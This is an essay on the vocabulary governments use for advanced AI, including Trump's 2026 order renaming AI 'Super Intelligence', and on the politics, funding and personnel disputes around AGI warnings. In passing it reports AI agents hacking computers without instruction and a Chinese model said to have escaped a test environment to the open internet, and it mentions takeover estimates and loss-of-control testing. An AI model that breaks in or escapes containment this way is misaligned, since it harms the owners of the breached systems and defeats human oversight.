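When the Pentagon replaced "UFO" with "UAP", it gave pilots a blander term to use in reports. For years governments also chose bland terms for the most capable AI systems, writing about "frontier" or "advanced" AI and rarely about AGI. Then in September 2026 President Trump made a much less bland term, "Super Intelligence", the US executive branch's name for all AI.

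An official text may use a mild word because its drafters feared ridicule, or only because they wanted a term that a lawyer could use. Comparing texts with different purposes helps a little to distinguish these motives.

### Frontier, general-purpose and advanced

In October 2024 President Biden signed a National Security Memorandum on how defence and intelligence agencies should use AI and guard against its dangers. It used the term "frontier AI" rather than AGI, meaning general-purpose systems near the cutting edge of performance on widely accepted benchmarks. But it directed the government's AI Safety Institute to test whether models could behave maliciously on their own or automate the development of other dangerous models, and many AGI scenarios depend on that second ability.

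Ben Buchanan, Biden's AI adviser, was close to this work and seems to have had AGI in mind, since he discussed it in an interview with Ezra Klein a few months later. This is decent evidence that the official wording was milder than what some people privately thought, though it doesn't show why.

The European Union's AI Act, also from 2024, regulates "general-purpose AI" and adds stricter duties for models with "systemic risk". It presumes such a risk if a developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train the model. The preamble mentions models that copy themselves or train other models, so this act too describes parts of an AGI scenario in neutral language.

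Two governments also dropped "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. In February 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and in June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, said the institute would concentrate on serious threats such as weapons and cyber-attacks, not on bias or free speech. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, complained of censorship and regulation under the guise of national security. Both men seem to have worried that "safety" suggested policing speech, a political association that has little to do with science fiction. The new name did not stop the British institute from studying loss of control, and in July 2025 it announced a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions.

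Trump's early orders mostly used the plain term "AI". A January 2025 order (Federal Register, 2025) made "global AI dominance" national policy, and the Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) described a race for dominance in developing AI. Neither passage defined what would count as achieving dominance.

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, was more specific about capabilities. It refers to "advanced AI" and creates a category called the "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models belong in it, using a classified test of their ability to attack computers. Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, according to the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The Congressional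 Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack.

The order's section on crime directs prosecutors to pursue people who use AI to break into computers. It doesn't cover AI agents that break in without anyone asking them to, as some did later that summer. By late September, a voluntary accord between Trump and six companies did include controls against unintended hacking.

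### Texts that name AGI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged it to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. The commission defined AGI roughly as AI at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. It also wanted the government to offer long-term contracts to AI and data-centre companies. A respectable body was willing to name AGI openly, but it presented AGI as something to build before China does and did not ask Congress to prepare for AI that nobody could control.

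The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of AI. The committee's tasks include studying technologies that could lead to AGI and adversaries' efforts to develop it. A Pentagon analyst who wants to write about AGI can therefore cite an act of Congress, which is safer than citing a think tank's report.

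RAND went furthest, in a September 2026 strategy paper with "Superintelligence" in its title, which Clark (2026) summarises in *Import AI 473*. The paper's goals include ensuring "humanity's survival with agency", and it compares seven broad strategies. In one, the United States dominates AI and suppresses its rivals. In another, it seeks a verifiable worldwide halt above certain thresholds. The bleakest assumes that prevention has failed and calls for the government to build self-sustaining settlements hardened against AI-enabled threats. RAND doesn't choose among the strategies, but recommends spending money now to keep the government's options open. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which has an interest in how Washington thinks about the subject, but his account of the paper is mostly descriptive.

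The texts that name AGI or superintelligence make recommendations or order studies, while those with milder wording mostly tell someone to test, report or regulate particular systems. The defence act names AGI even though it is binding law, but no company has to work out whether its model is AGI in order to obey it. Legal convenience can therefore explain most of the difference in vocabulary. Stigma may have contributed, but it isn't needed to explain the wording of these texts.

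### The case for the milder words

Regulators need to be able to tell whether a rule applies. A company can estimate how many calculations it used in training, and the National Security Agency can run its cyber test, but there is no agreed test for AGI. If the EU had attached its duties to "AGI", a developer facing a fine could have argued for years that its model still couldn't do some task that most people can.

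Milder words also let officials cooperate without agreeing about the future of AI. An official who considers AGI impossible can still support testing "frontier" models for their ability to help make a biological weapon. Drafters may also assume that colleagues are less likely to laugh at a memo about advanced AI than at one about superintelligence. The evidence for that assumption is thin, since the "killer robots" label mattered little in Young and Carpenter's survey, although deputy secretaries in a meeting could react differently.

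### What the milder words leave out

"Frontier" and "advanced" describe a system's position relative to others. The frontier model of 2024 helped people write emails and computer code, and the frontier model of 2030 might run a company, but the same word would fit both. A reader who sees "frontier AI" in every annual briefing can't tell from the term whether anything fundamental has changed. "AGI" is vague, but it refers to a threshold, so it leads readers to ask what to do when somebody crosses it.

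Measurable terms also draw attention to whatever is easiest to measure. Mitre's million programmers would almost certainly meet the test in Order 14409, since excellent programmers can usually find ways to break into computers. The resulting response, early government access and faster software repair, would be useful, but it wouldn't help a deputy secretary decide what to do about a company with a workforce larger than most armies, or about a million programmers who had stopped taking instructions. Planning for those problems requires a document that describes the scenario.

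Drafters could have used a measurable term in the rules and described the scenario plainly in the introduction. The preamble to the EU's AI Act comes fairly close to this.

### "Super Intelligence"

Trump was calling AI "super intelligence" before he made the term official in Executive Order 14434, which he signed on 29 September. About a week earlier, Croxton (2026) explained in *'Super Intelligence'* that the president was trying to rebrand AI with an existing term of art. The White House published the order the day he signed it, in *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026).

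The order directs agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law allows. It also states that the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms in any applicable setting. Agencies don't have to change existing regulations, contracts, grants or historical documents. The stated reason is that today's systems far exceed what people imagined when they coined the old name. The Hindustan Times, which printed the full text, gave a more practical reason, which was to improve the public's increasingly negative view of AI. It cited a poll in which 73% of respondents said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

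For now, the order gives "Super Intelligence" the same meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law. According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*, that is a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect real or virtual environments. This includes a spam filter, which predicts whether an email is junk. The definition less clearly covers an AI system that has begun to pursue goals nobody gave it, although a lawyer could argue that such a system qualifies because its makers set its original objectives.

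TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* noted that researchers already used "superintelligence" in a much narrower sense. Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts considered the term more aspirational than accurate.

### The missing definition

The order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of "Super Intelligence". He had to assess whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the existing definition of AI. Only Congress can change the statute, and the order doesn't require anyone to publish the proposal, as the law firm Arnold & Porter noted in *What’s In A Name?* (2026). No draft seems to have become public by the end of November.

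A narrow definition could restore some of the term's technical meaning. If Congress limited it to systems that outperform experts in most fields, officials could use "Super Intelligence" for roughly what researchers mean by superintelligence, though agencies would need another name for simpler software such as spam filters. But the order calls for a definition that reflects the capabilities described in its opening section, which is about amplifying human ingenuity and unlocking creativity. A drafter who followed that section closely would define the term as AI that is good for people, and an analyst couldn't easily use it to describe a danger.

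### How agencies complied

Compliance was quick but uneven. The National Institute of Standards and Technology's web page on AI, which dates from 2017, is now called *Super intelligence* (2017) and shows a modification on 30 September, the day after the order. But the web page for the White House's own *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the change still had "Lead the World in AI" in its menu.

In October the State Department extended the new wording to emails, speeches and official titles (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026, *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*). The Navy told its commands not to "use or endorse" the old terms and gave them 30 days to review their material (*U.S. Navy Mandates Shift in All Official Communications*). Its policy covers strategic assessments and wargame documents, where an officer might well want to describe an AGI scenario.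 The National Institutes of Health was less strict and only warned readers that they might see both terms for a while.

On 13 November the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office. Its head, Cameron Stanley, spoke of harnessing "sovereign Super Intelligence" for military superiority, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*. But the department said existing programmes would continue as before, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported that experts urged the Pentagon to publish more about the office, as it had under the old name.

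The best account of how staff reacted is Space.com's *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, which draws on an internal NASA plan and recordings of a staff meeting. NASA told employees to write "generative SI" instead of "generative AI" and did not even let them add "formerly known as AI". They could still use terms such as "machine learning" and "large language models". One participant objected that artificial intelligence and super intelligence "have two different meanings" and that science communicators had a responsibility to say the change would confuse people. Another employee compared the old term to Voldemort, the *Harry Potter* villain whose name people are afraid to say.

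This is a small piece of evidence about candour. NASA staff raised a technical objection to a presidential policy in front of their managers, and a meeting leader encouraged them to send it to the agency's leadership through an anonymous online "idea box". However, those who spoke to a reporter did so anonymously. Complaining about a confusing word is also much safer than warning that AI might escape human control.

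### From wording to loyalty

The order contains no penalty for using the old name. On 8 October, however, Trump posted that the White House considers anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" instead of "Super Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY", as Arnold & Porter reported. He mentioned no punishment, but on 27 October he promised to ban the old term "in all relevant documents, and everything else", in a post quoted by RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026). After the midterm elections he said the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make his term mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) noted that a binding rule would probably need a formal rule-making process and could face a free-speech challenge.

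These posts add a career risk unrelated to the content of a warning. An official who writes "AI" out of habit can now look disloyal, even if she is only describing a payroll system. Using the approved term may hurt her credibility with other audiences. Adam Kinzinger, a former Republican congressman and a critic of Trump, said he would "immediately disregard" anything from a person who backed the phrase, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat*. He probably meant people who choose to use it, but a civil servant writing a memo doesn't have that choice.

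Foreign governments don't have to follow the order. After Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and said both sides had agreed to the term, according to Axios. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", The Express Tribune reported. The difference is harmless if both names mean AI in general. But a Chinese diplomat who understood "super intelligence" in its older sense would expect to discuss machines that outthink people, and might be surprised by an agenda about cybersecurity.

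### What the analyst can write now

Before September 2026, a civil servant who wrote "superintelligence" in a briefing ran a small risk, and her colleagues could infer that she took the idea seriously. Now everyone has to write "Super Intelligence", so readers can't learn anything from the phrase about the writer's beliefs or the machine. The word carries much less stigma inside the government because it no longer has a technical meaning.

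The analyst who wants to warn her deputy secretary about superintelligence in the older sense has several imperfect options:

| What she could write | What he may picture | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence | Any AI, including his spam filter | It doesn't indicate how capable the system is |
| superintelligence, as one word | The same thing, misspelt | He has to notice a missing space |
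| Frontier SI | The best systems on sale this year | It will mean something different next year |
| AGI | A remote worker or a digital god | The order doesn't mention it, so she can't be sure it is allowed |
| "Software that outperforms the best human experts in almost every field" | Roughly what she means | It is long, and other offices may describe the same thing differently |

The description is probably the best of these for a single briefing. She has to say what the system can do, and he can't dismiss it over its name. Descriptions work less well across a whole government, because people need a shared term to find one another's work, assign responsibility and ask for money. An analyst at the Energy Department who wrote about "systems beyond expert human performance" might never discover that a Navy officer had written about "strategically decisive SI".

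The change also makes official silence harder to measure. The National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* warned companies that a document without the words "artificial intelligence" may simply be using the new term. Researchers also have the opposite problem, because a document that uses the new term may not discuss superintelligence in the older sense. Suppose an agency produces 500 documents a year about AI and five of them do. A search that ignored the space between the words would once have found about five documents, but would now find all 500. Someone who only counted the results might conclude that officials became less afraid to discuss superintelligence in October 2026, when they had only followed instructions to use the new term.

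The order may still help the analyst get her page into the briefing. She can put "Super Intelligence" in the heading, and colleagues may be less willing to laugh at a term the president uses. But the deputy secretary could assume from the heading that the page is about chatbots and skip to ransomware.

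## Reported cases: industry ties, philanthropic money and party labels

A deputy secretary who can't fault the wording of the analyst's page may still suspect that an AI company or a rich donor is behind it, or that it reflects the other party's politics. Both suspicions have some basis. But very few public cases show an official losing a job over such suspicions, and in the best-known one the reported reason was the official's former employer, not anything the official had said about AGI.

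### The fellows in Congress

In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an investigation of Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundation has close links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has come to see AI as a threat to humanity's survival.

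Politico found that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had in effect created. Three senators who led on AI legislation for the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license advanced AI, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Politico also listed much larger grants:

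| Recipient | Amount | When |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank | $97 million | Before its 2019 launch, and 2021 |
| OpenAI | $30 million | 2017 |
| RAND, for work on AI and biosecurity | $15.5 million | April and May 2023 |
| Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million | Late 2022 |
| First group of Horizon fellows | Nearly $3 million | 2022 |

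Critics complained about both the subject and the money. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought a fixation on extinction would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and privacy. She also expected licensing to protect the leading companies from competition. Tim Stretton, of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, said fellows shouldn't work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had co-written a White House document on AI and civil rights, called the fear of catastrophe "speculative science fiction" and accused the funders of planting people around Washington. These complaints go together easily because someone who finds a danger absurd has to explain why intelligent people keep warning about it, and money is an obvious explanation.

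Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows, and that the idea of a financial motive was misguided. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said the programme didn't pursue particular policies or screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. However, Open Philanthropy had written in a 2022 document that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. It also wrote that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Senators' offices said the senators made their own decisions.

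Moskovitz had joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021, and one of Open Philanthropy's senior staff sat on the company's board. Moskovitz promised to put any returns into his philanthropy. That would stop him from profiting personally, but his foundation would still have more to spend if Anthropic did well.

Politico's evidence shows that a donor with strong views placed people close to the drafting of AI laws, but it is much weaker evidence that any fellow changed a bill to please the donor. The connection did not obviously hurt the fellows either, since the Senate Commerce Committee hired one of them full-time. In its summary of the investigation, Fortune (2023) said the organisation was "covertly" wielding influence, although Politico had found many of the placements on Horizon's own website.

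### The sceptics' own fear

Politico's follow-up that December, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, was harsher. Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher, called effective altruism a "cult", and another researcher described "an epic infiltration". Several critics wouldn't give their names because effective altruist donors funded their work in this small field, and they feared retaliation or losing grants if they openly doubted the risk of extinction.

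Connell also claimed that her superiors at a Johns Hopkins centre had pressed researchers to focus on catastrophic risks to win Open Philanthropy grants. The centre replied that its work on large biological threats long predated its first grant from the foundation. Roel Dobbe, a Dutch researcher, had stopped describing his field as "AI safety" because he considered the phrase tainted.

Few civil servants depend on these donors, so the analyst has little reason to share the researchers' fear. But she may rely on the researchers' reports. If a sceptical expert has softened his doubts to keep a grant, she will overestimate how far experts agree with her. Orpheus found the reverse in 2023, when advocates in Washington were softening their warnings to seem serious.

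### Whether AGI talk serves the companies

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, argued more broadly in 2025 that the promise of AGI helps companies justify enormous spending on data centres and puts their needs ahead of other public goals. It cites a reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that defined AGI as AI able to generate $100 billion in profits.

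AI Now believes that warnings of extinction have a similar effect. These warnings portray AI as extremely powerful, which may attract customers and investors, and they encourage the idea that the United States must keep it out of China's hands. On this view, the deputy secretary should distrust the analyst's page even if the analyst has never met anyone from an AI company, because the analyst would be helping the companies unintentionally.

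O'Shaughnessy gave practical examples in 2023. The safety commitments that the White House had just negotiated with leading developers applied only to models more powerful than any then available, which left products already on sale largely unaffected. Sam Altman of OpenAI won bipartisan praise for his candour when he testified to Congress, although he proposed licences for future systems and avoided hard questions about privacy and copyright.

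These examples show that talk of future dangers can be convenient for a company, but not whether the dangers are real. A company can benefit from fear of a real danger, as smoke alarm makers do from fear of fire.

If warnings mainly served the industry, AI companies should usually welcome the resulting rules, but their record is mixed. Altman urged Congress to license advanced AI, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed licensing in June 2023 because it looked "like picking winners". In 2024 OpenAI opposed a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models guard against catastrophic harm. Levine argued that such rules would cost rich companies most and favour start-ups, which many experts disputed. Rules could favour either group. A fixed cost of $10 million is trivial to a company with $10 billion in revenue and ruinous to one with $5 million, unless the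 law exempts the smaller company.

Many people who warn about AI also have little to gain from the companies' success. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks, and Yoshua Bengio, a prominent researcher who shares his fears, has spent most of his career at a university. They might enjoy the attention, but most people who testify to Congress share that motive.

### The charge against Anthropic

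In October 2025 Clark published an essay that called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", as 404 Media reported. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, responded that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending rules to suit the companies they are supposed to control. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that Sacks also chiefly blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups.

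Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Anthropic's chief executive replied at more length in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He said AI companies should be honest about both risks and benefits, and strongly agreed with Vice President JD Vance about the need for applications that help people. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reported that Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, had defended Anthropic. Hoffman is a major Democratic donor, so his support probably didn't help Anthropic with a Republican White House.

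Sacks's charge fits badly with the state law Anthropic had most recently endorsed. Most of the duties in California's SB 53, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which exempts nearly every start-up. But Anthropic markets itself as the careful AI company, and a law requiring precautions it already takes would cost it less than it would cost its large rivals. So Anthropic could have a commercial interest in the law and also believe what it says about the danger.

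Sacks is a venture capitalist, and the White House gave him an ethics waiver that let him work on AI policy while keeping some investments. According to the waiver, these weren't large enough to affect his work. If a financial interest were enough to disqualify someone's views on AI, officials would have to ignore Sacks as well as Anthropic.

### How "doomer" became a political label

"Doomer" began as internet slang for people pessimistic about oil supplies and the climate. By 2023 people in technology were using it for those who thought AI would probably kill everyone. The philosopher Émile Torres, a former effective altruist, used it in roughly that sense when speaking to Politico to distinguish these people from those who expected a controllable superintelligence.

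Vance set the administration's tone in a speech at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025. He said the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". He also told governments to ask who would benefit when a large established company requested safety rules. The speech both dismissed safety concerns and raised the suspicion of regulatory capture, months before Sacks accused Anthropic of it.

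In August 2025 Sacks said that the "Doomer narratives" had been wrong. He argued that the leading models were performing about equally well, whereas people had feared that one would race ahead by improving itself. An official could have disputed that factual claim with evidence, but the label "Doomer" made it easy to lump together people who expected extinction and people who only wanted companies to test their products.

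In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI, Claude, for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'", in a post reproduced by Independent Sentinel's *Anthropic Wants Power Reserved for Elected Officials*. President Trump called it a "radical left, woke company". Hegseth linked the company's two conditions to effective altruism, the movement best known in Washington for fearing AGI, although neither condition had much to do with AGI.

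Valerie Wirtschafter said on a podcast from the think tank Brookings that she thought the White House had seen Anthropic as more concerned with risk than its competitors, or as "Biden administration coded". She noted that Amodei had skipped Trump's inauguration and that the company had opposed federal efforts to override state AI laws. Two Biden officials had also joined the company. Elizabeth Kelly had run the AI Safety Institute, and Tarun Chhabra had handled technology at the National Security Council. An AI company that feared extinction might have had a much easier time if it had hired Republicans and praised the president.

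Anthropic seems to have drawn the same conclusion. The Daily Beast's *Trump's MAGA Stooge Slithers Into Controversial New Job* reported that the company was using a former Trump press aide as a consultant, and that its quarterly lobbying spending had risen from $180,000 in early 2024 to $1.1 million at the end of 2025. These efforts didn't end the conflict. In June 2026 the government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to take its newest models offline. The White House said the company had given an entity with ties to the Chinese Communist Party access to one of them. But Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) quoted a source familiar with the administration's thinking who blamed Anthropic for failing to "appreciate the ideological differences".

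By September 2026, the label "Democratic propaganda" fitted concerns about AI even less well, because many executives and Republicans shared them. Hallas (2026), in *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate*, reported that Trump was largely dismissing these concerns as fearmongering, which put him at odds with industry leaders and Congress.

### Campaign money on both sides

The campaign spending mostly set one part of the AI industry against another. In August 2025 the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million in commitments. The fund supports light national rules instead of state laws. Its first declared target was Alex Bores, a Democrat running for Congress who had sponsored New York's law on advanced AI.

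Two former members of Congress, Republican Chris Stewart and Democrat Brad Carson, set up a rival network called Public First to support candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026. In April, the company registered an employee-funded political action committee to back candidates from both parties.

Leading the Future and Public First each support both Republicans and Democrats, so their spending gives voters little reason to see concern about AI as a party position. The spending could still frighten legislators. A House member who proposes strict AI rules might face millions of dollars in hostile advertising, and she would have to respond even if the ads never mentioned AI. A civil servant doesn't run for office, but she may notice if her department's supporters in Congress become more cautious.

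### How far apart the parties are

In a Pew Research Center survey in June 2025, 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. In an office that matched those figures and had equal numbers from each party, a colleague who assumed that a worried official was a Democrat would be right about half the time. Republicans, whose party held the White House, were considerably more confident than Democrats that the government could regulate AI well. The survey question was about AI in general, so worries about jobs or false information could account for most of the answers.

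The clearest recorded vote of 2025 also crossed party lines. In July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove from Trump's budget bill a provision that would have discouraged states from enforcing their own AI laws for years. But the vote wasn't about superintelligence, and many Republicans who opposed the provision wanted to protect children, musicians or the powers of the states.

That September, Blumenthal and the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would make developers submit advanced AI to a federal programme that tests for dangers including loss of control. The bill explicitly mentions superintelligence. Hawley had worked with Blumenthal on licensing since 2023. That year another Republican, Mitt Romney, said that expert testimony had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Members of Congress from both parties discuss AGI, though fear of extinction is more common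 among Democrats.

Some of the early doubters were Democrats. In 2023 Senator Cory Booker told Politico that he was concerned about a "Terminator nightmare" but considered the uses of AI in hiring and advertising more immediate. Rep. Ted Lieu wondered why groups backed by technology money lobbied him about existential threats and seldom about biased facial recognition. About two years after some on the left saw warnings of existential threats as a billionaires' distraction, some on the right saw the same warnings as left-wing ideology. An official who had worded a warning to please one group would have offended the other.

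Concern about China gives members of both parties a safer way to discuss advanced AI. In June, Budd (2026), a North Carolina Republican, cited the government's tests of a Chinese model in a letter telling the administration that the US's ability to "evaluate, monitor, and understand" frontier AI would only become more critical. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, made a similar argument in August, warning that a Chinese model had escaped from a test environment and reached the open internet.

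The November 2026 elections are hard to interpret as a verdict on AGI because voters were also angry about data centres. A candidate who attacked AI companies over electricity bills could win or lose without anyone considering whether AI might escape human control. The parties differ most visibly in whether their politicians are willing to contradict Trump, which matters a great deal to a political appointee and less to the public.

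### Officials who lost or left their jobs

Most of the public personnel cases from 2025 and 2026 involve the Commerce Department's small AI testing centre, the former AI Safety Institute.

| Official | What is confirmed | What people allege | Were AGI views the reported reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly, director | She left in February 2025, soon after Trump took office | Nothing specific | No |
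| Collin Burns, chosen as director | The department replaced him within days in April 2026 | The White House objected to his time at Anthropic | No |
| Chris Fall, director | He resigned in July 2026 after about three months | The White House forced him out | No |

Burns's case is the closest to a career penalty. He had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the Commerce Department had picked him to run the centre but chose Fall instead while Burns was still in the hiring process. A department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction.

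MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* cites a similar report from The Hill that the White House pushed Burns out four days after he started. Khanna wrote that "many believe" hostility to Anthropic was behind the removal, and asked the department for its justification. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports that the director was hired and fired within days but gives no reason.

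The Anthropic explanation is plausible, because the Pentagon had declared the company a national security risk only weeks earlier. Commerce neither confirmed nor denied it in its statement, and the reports seem to rest on unnamed sources. None of the reports attributes the removal to Burns's opinions about AGI. At OpenAI he had been a lead author of a 2023 paper on how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Someone at Commerce presumably knew this when the department chose him, so his interest in superintelligence didn't rule him out. The administration could also tolerate Anthropic when it was useful. Mitchell notes a report that the National Security Agency was using the company's newest model at the time.

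The evidence on Fall is even weaker. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes the department's statement about his departure, and NDTV reports that the administration gave no reason for it. Khanna's letter first says Fall resigned, then says public reporting indicated the White House had "abruptly ousted" both men. Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, so he was unlikely to be suspected of being a Democrat.

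Kelly's exit looks like ordinary turnover. South China Morning Post's *Head of US AI Safety Institute to leave as Trump shifts course* connects it to the change of administration, and people who lead a departing president's new projects often leave. Her staff faced a separate threat that month because the administration was planning to dismiss probationary employees across the government. Fortune (2025) explained that most of the institute's staff were still on probation because it was barely a year old. Someone who knew only that AI safety staff were at risk could easily have thought they were being targeted for their views rather than their length of service.

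Officials who dismissed doomers left too. Sacks gave up his White House role in March 2026, and by June his colleague Sriram Krishnan was preparing to leave, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). These departures don't show that dismissing doomers ended their careers.

In March 2024 VentureBeat reported, citing anonymous sources, that some staff at the institute's parent agency were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano because of his links to effective altruism. Christiano had publicly estimated a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover that killed many or most people. The Biden administration made him the institute's head of AI safety anyway, and Ars Technica called him an "AI doomer" in a headline. So someone with openly alarming views could get a senior technical job despite reported staff objections, at least under Biden.

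These cases are thin evidence of career harm. In two years, one reported removal has a credible link to an AI company, and none has a credible link to what an official said about AGI. The shortage of cases doesn't prove that officials are safe, because nobody reports on a candidate whom a White House aide crossed off a list, or on an analyst who stopped getting invitations. Burns's removal may also have discouraged other people from leaving AI companies for the government. That would leave officials with fewer colleagues who know how the systems work, even if nobody in government became more afraid to speak.

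### Conflicts of interest and guilt by association

An official has a conflict of interest when her decision could benefit her or someone close to her. Federal law generally bars executive-branch employees from working on matters that affect their own finances or a spouse's. A separate ethics rule usually bars them from working on specific matters involving an employer they left in the past year, unless the agency gives permission.

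Burns had a conflict of interest by this standard, since Anthropic was one of the companies whose models the centre tested. He could have sold any shares and left decisions about Anthropic to a deputy. That might have kept him out of much of the centre's work, which would have been a legitimate reason to choose somebody else. But the department didn't give that reason, and recusing himself wouldn't have removed the reported objection, which was that he came from a company the White House disliked.

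Congressional fellows are harder to judge because their funder is mostly interested in policy. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, told Politico that there should be "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". He imagined a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign-policy staff through a foundation that only seemed independent. Stretton's stricter rule would bar fellows from the subjects their funders care about. That would probably end most AI fellowships, because few foundations would pay for an AI fellow if they had no interest in AI policy. Zwetsloot argued that Congress needs its own experts to avoid depending on corporate lobbyists. Disclosure would be less disruptive and would let a senator discount the advice of a fellow whose funder has an obvious stake.

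Some other criticisms of effective altruists have no bearing on their advice. Critics told Politico about group houses, polyamory and a habit of signing with three initials. A more serious-sounding criticism of this kind traces money from one organisation to the next until everyone looks compromised. Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, found that most of the new AI think tanks in the city had links to effective altruism. An official who read widely about AGI would have struggled to avoid their work.

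The analyst has the same difficulty. She took her scenario of a million programmers from Mitre, who works at RAND. RAND has taken at least $15 million from Open Philanthropy and says its rules prevent funders from influencing its conclusions. If the deputy secretary asks, she can tell him about the grants and confirm that she owns no shares in AI companies. He would then have to decide whether the scenario is likely, and he could do that without knowing who paid for it.

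## Before and after: expert statements and senior endorsements

The analyst might do better to name people who agree with her than to explain who paid for her scenario. A Nobel laureate, the heads of several AI companies and a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff have signed warnings about advanced AI, so she can present the worry to the deputy secretary as theirs.

A public statement gives an official something to quote and shows her that other serious people share her concern. It can also create common knowledge, since she and a deputy secretary can both see who signed. The Center for AI Safety, which published the best-known statement, wrote in a short preface that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about AI's most severe risks, and that it wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts took them seriously.

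If statements give officials cover, those who had been silent should start speaking soon after one appears, and should cite it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two officials a month normally raise human extinction for the first time, and that 12 do so in the month after a statement. If eight of the 12 quote it, that is decent evidence that it gave them cover. If most of them quote a recent accident instead, the statement probably mattered less. If all 12 turn out to have been speaking for years, they weren't silent before the statement. Citations are only a rough guide, though, since an official may quote a Nobel laureate because that sounds better than giving her real reason.

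### One sentence in May 2023

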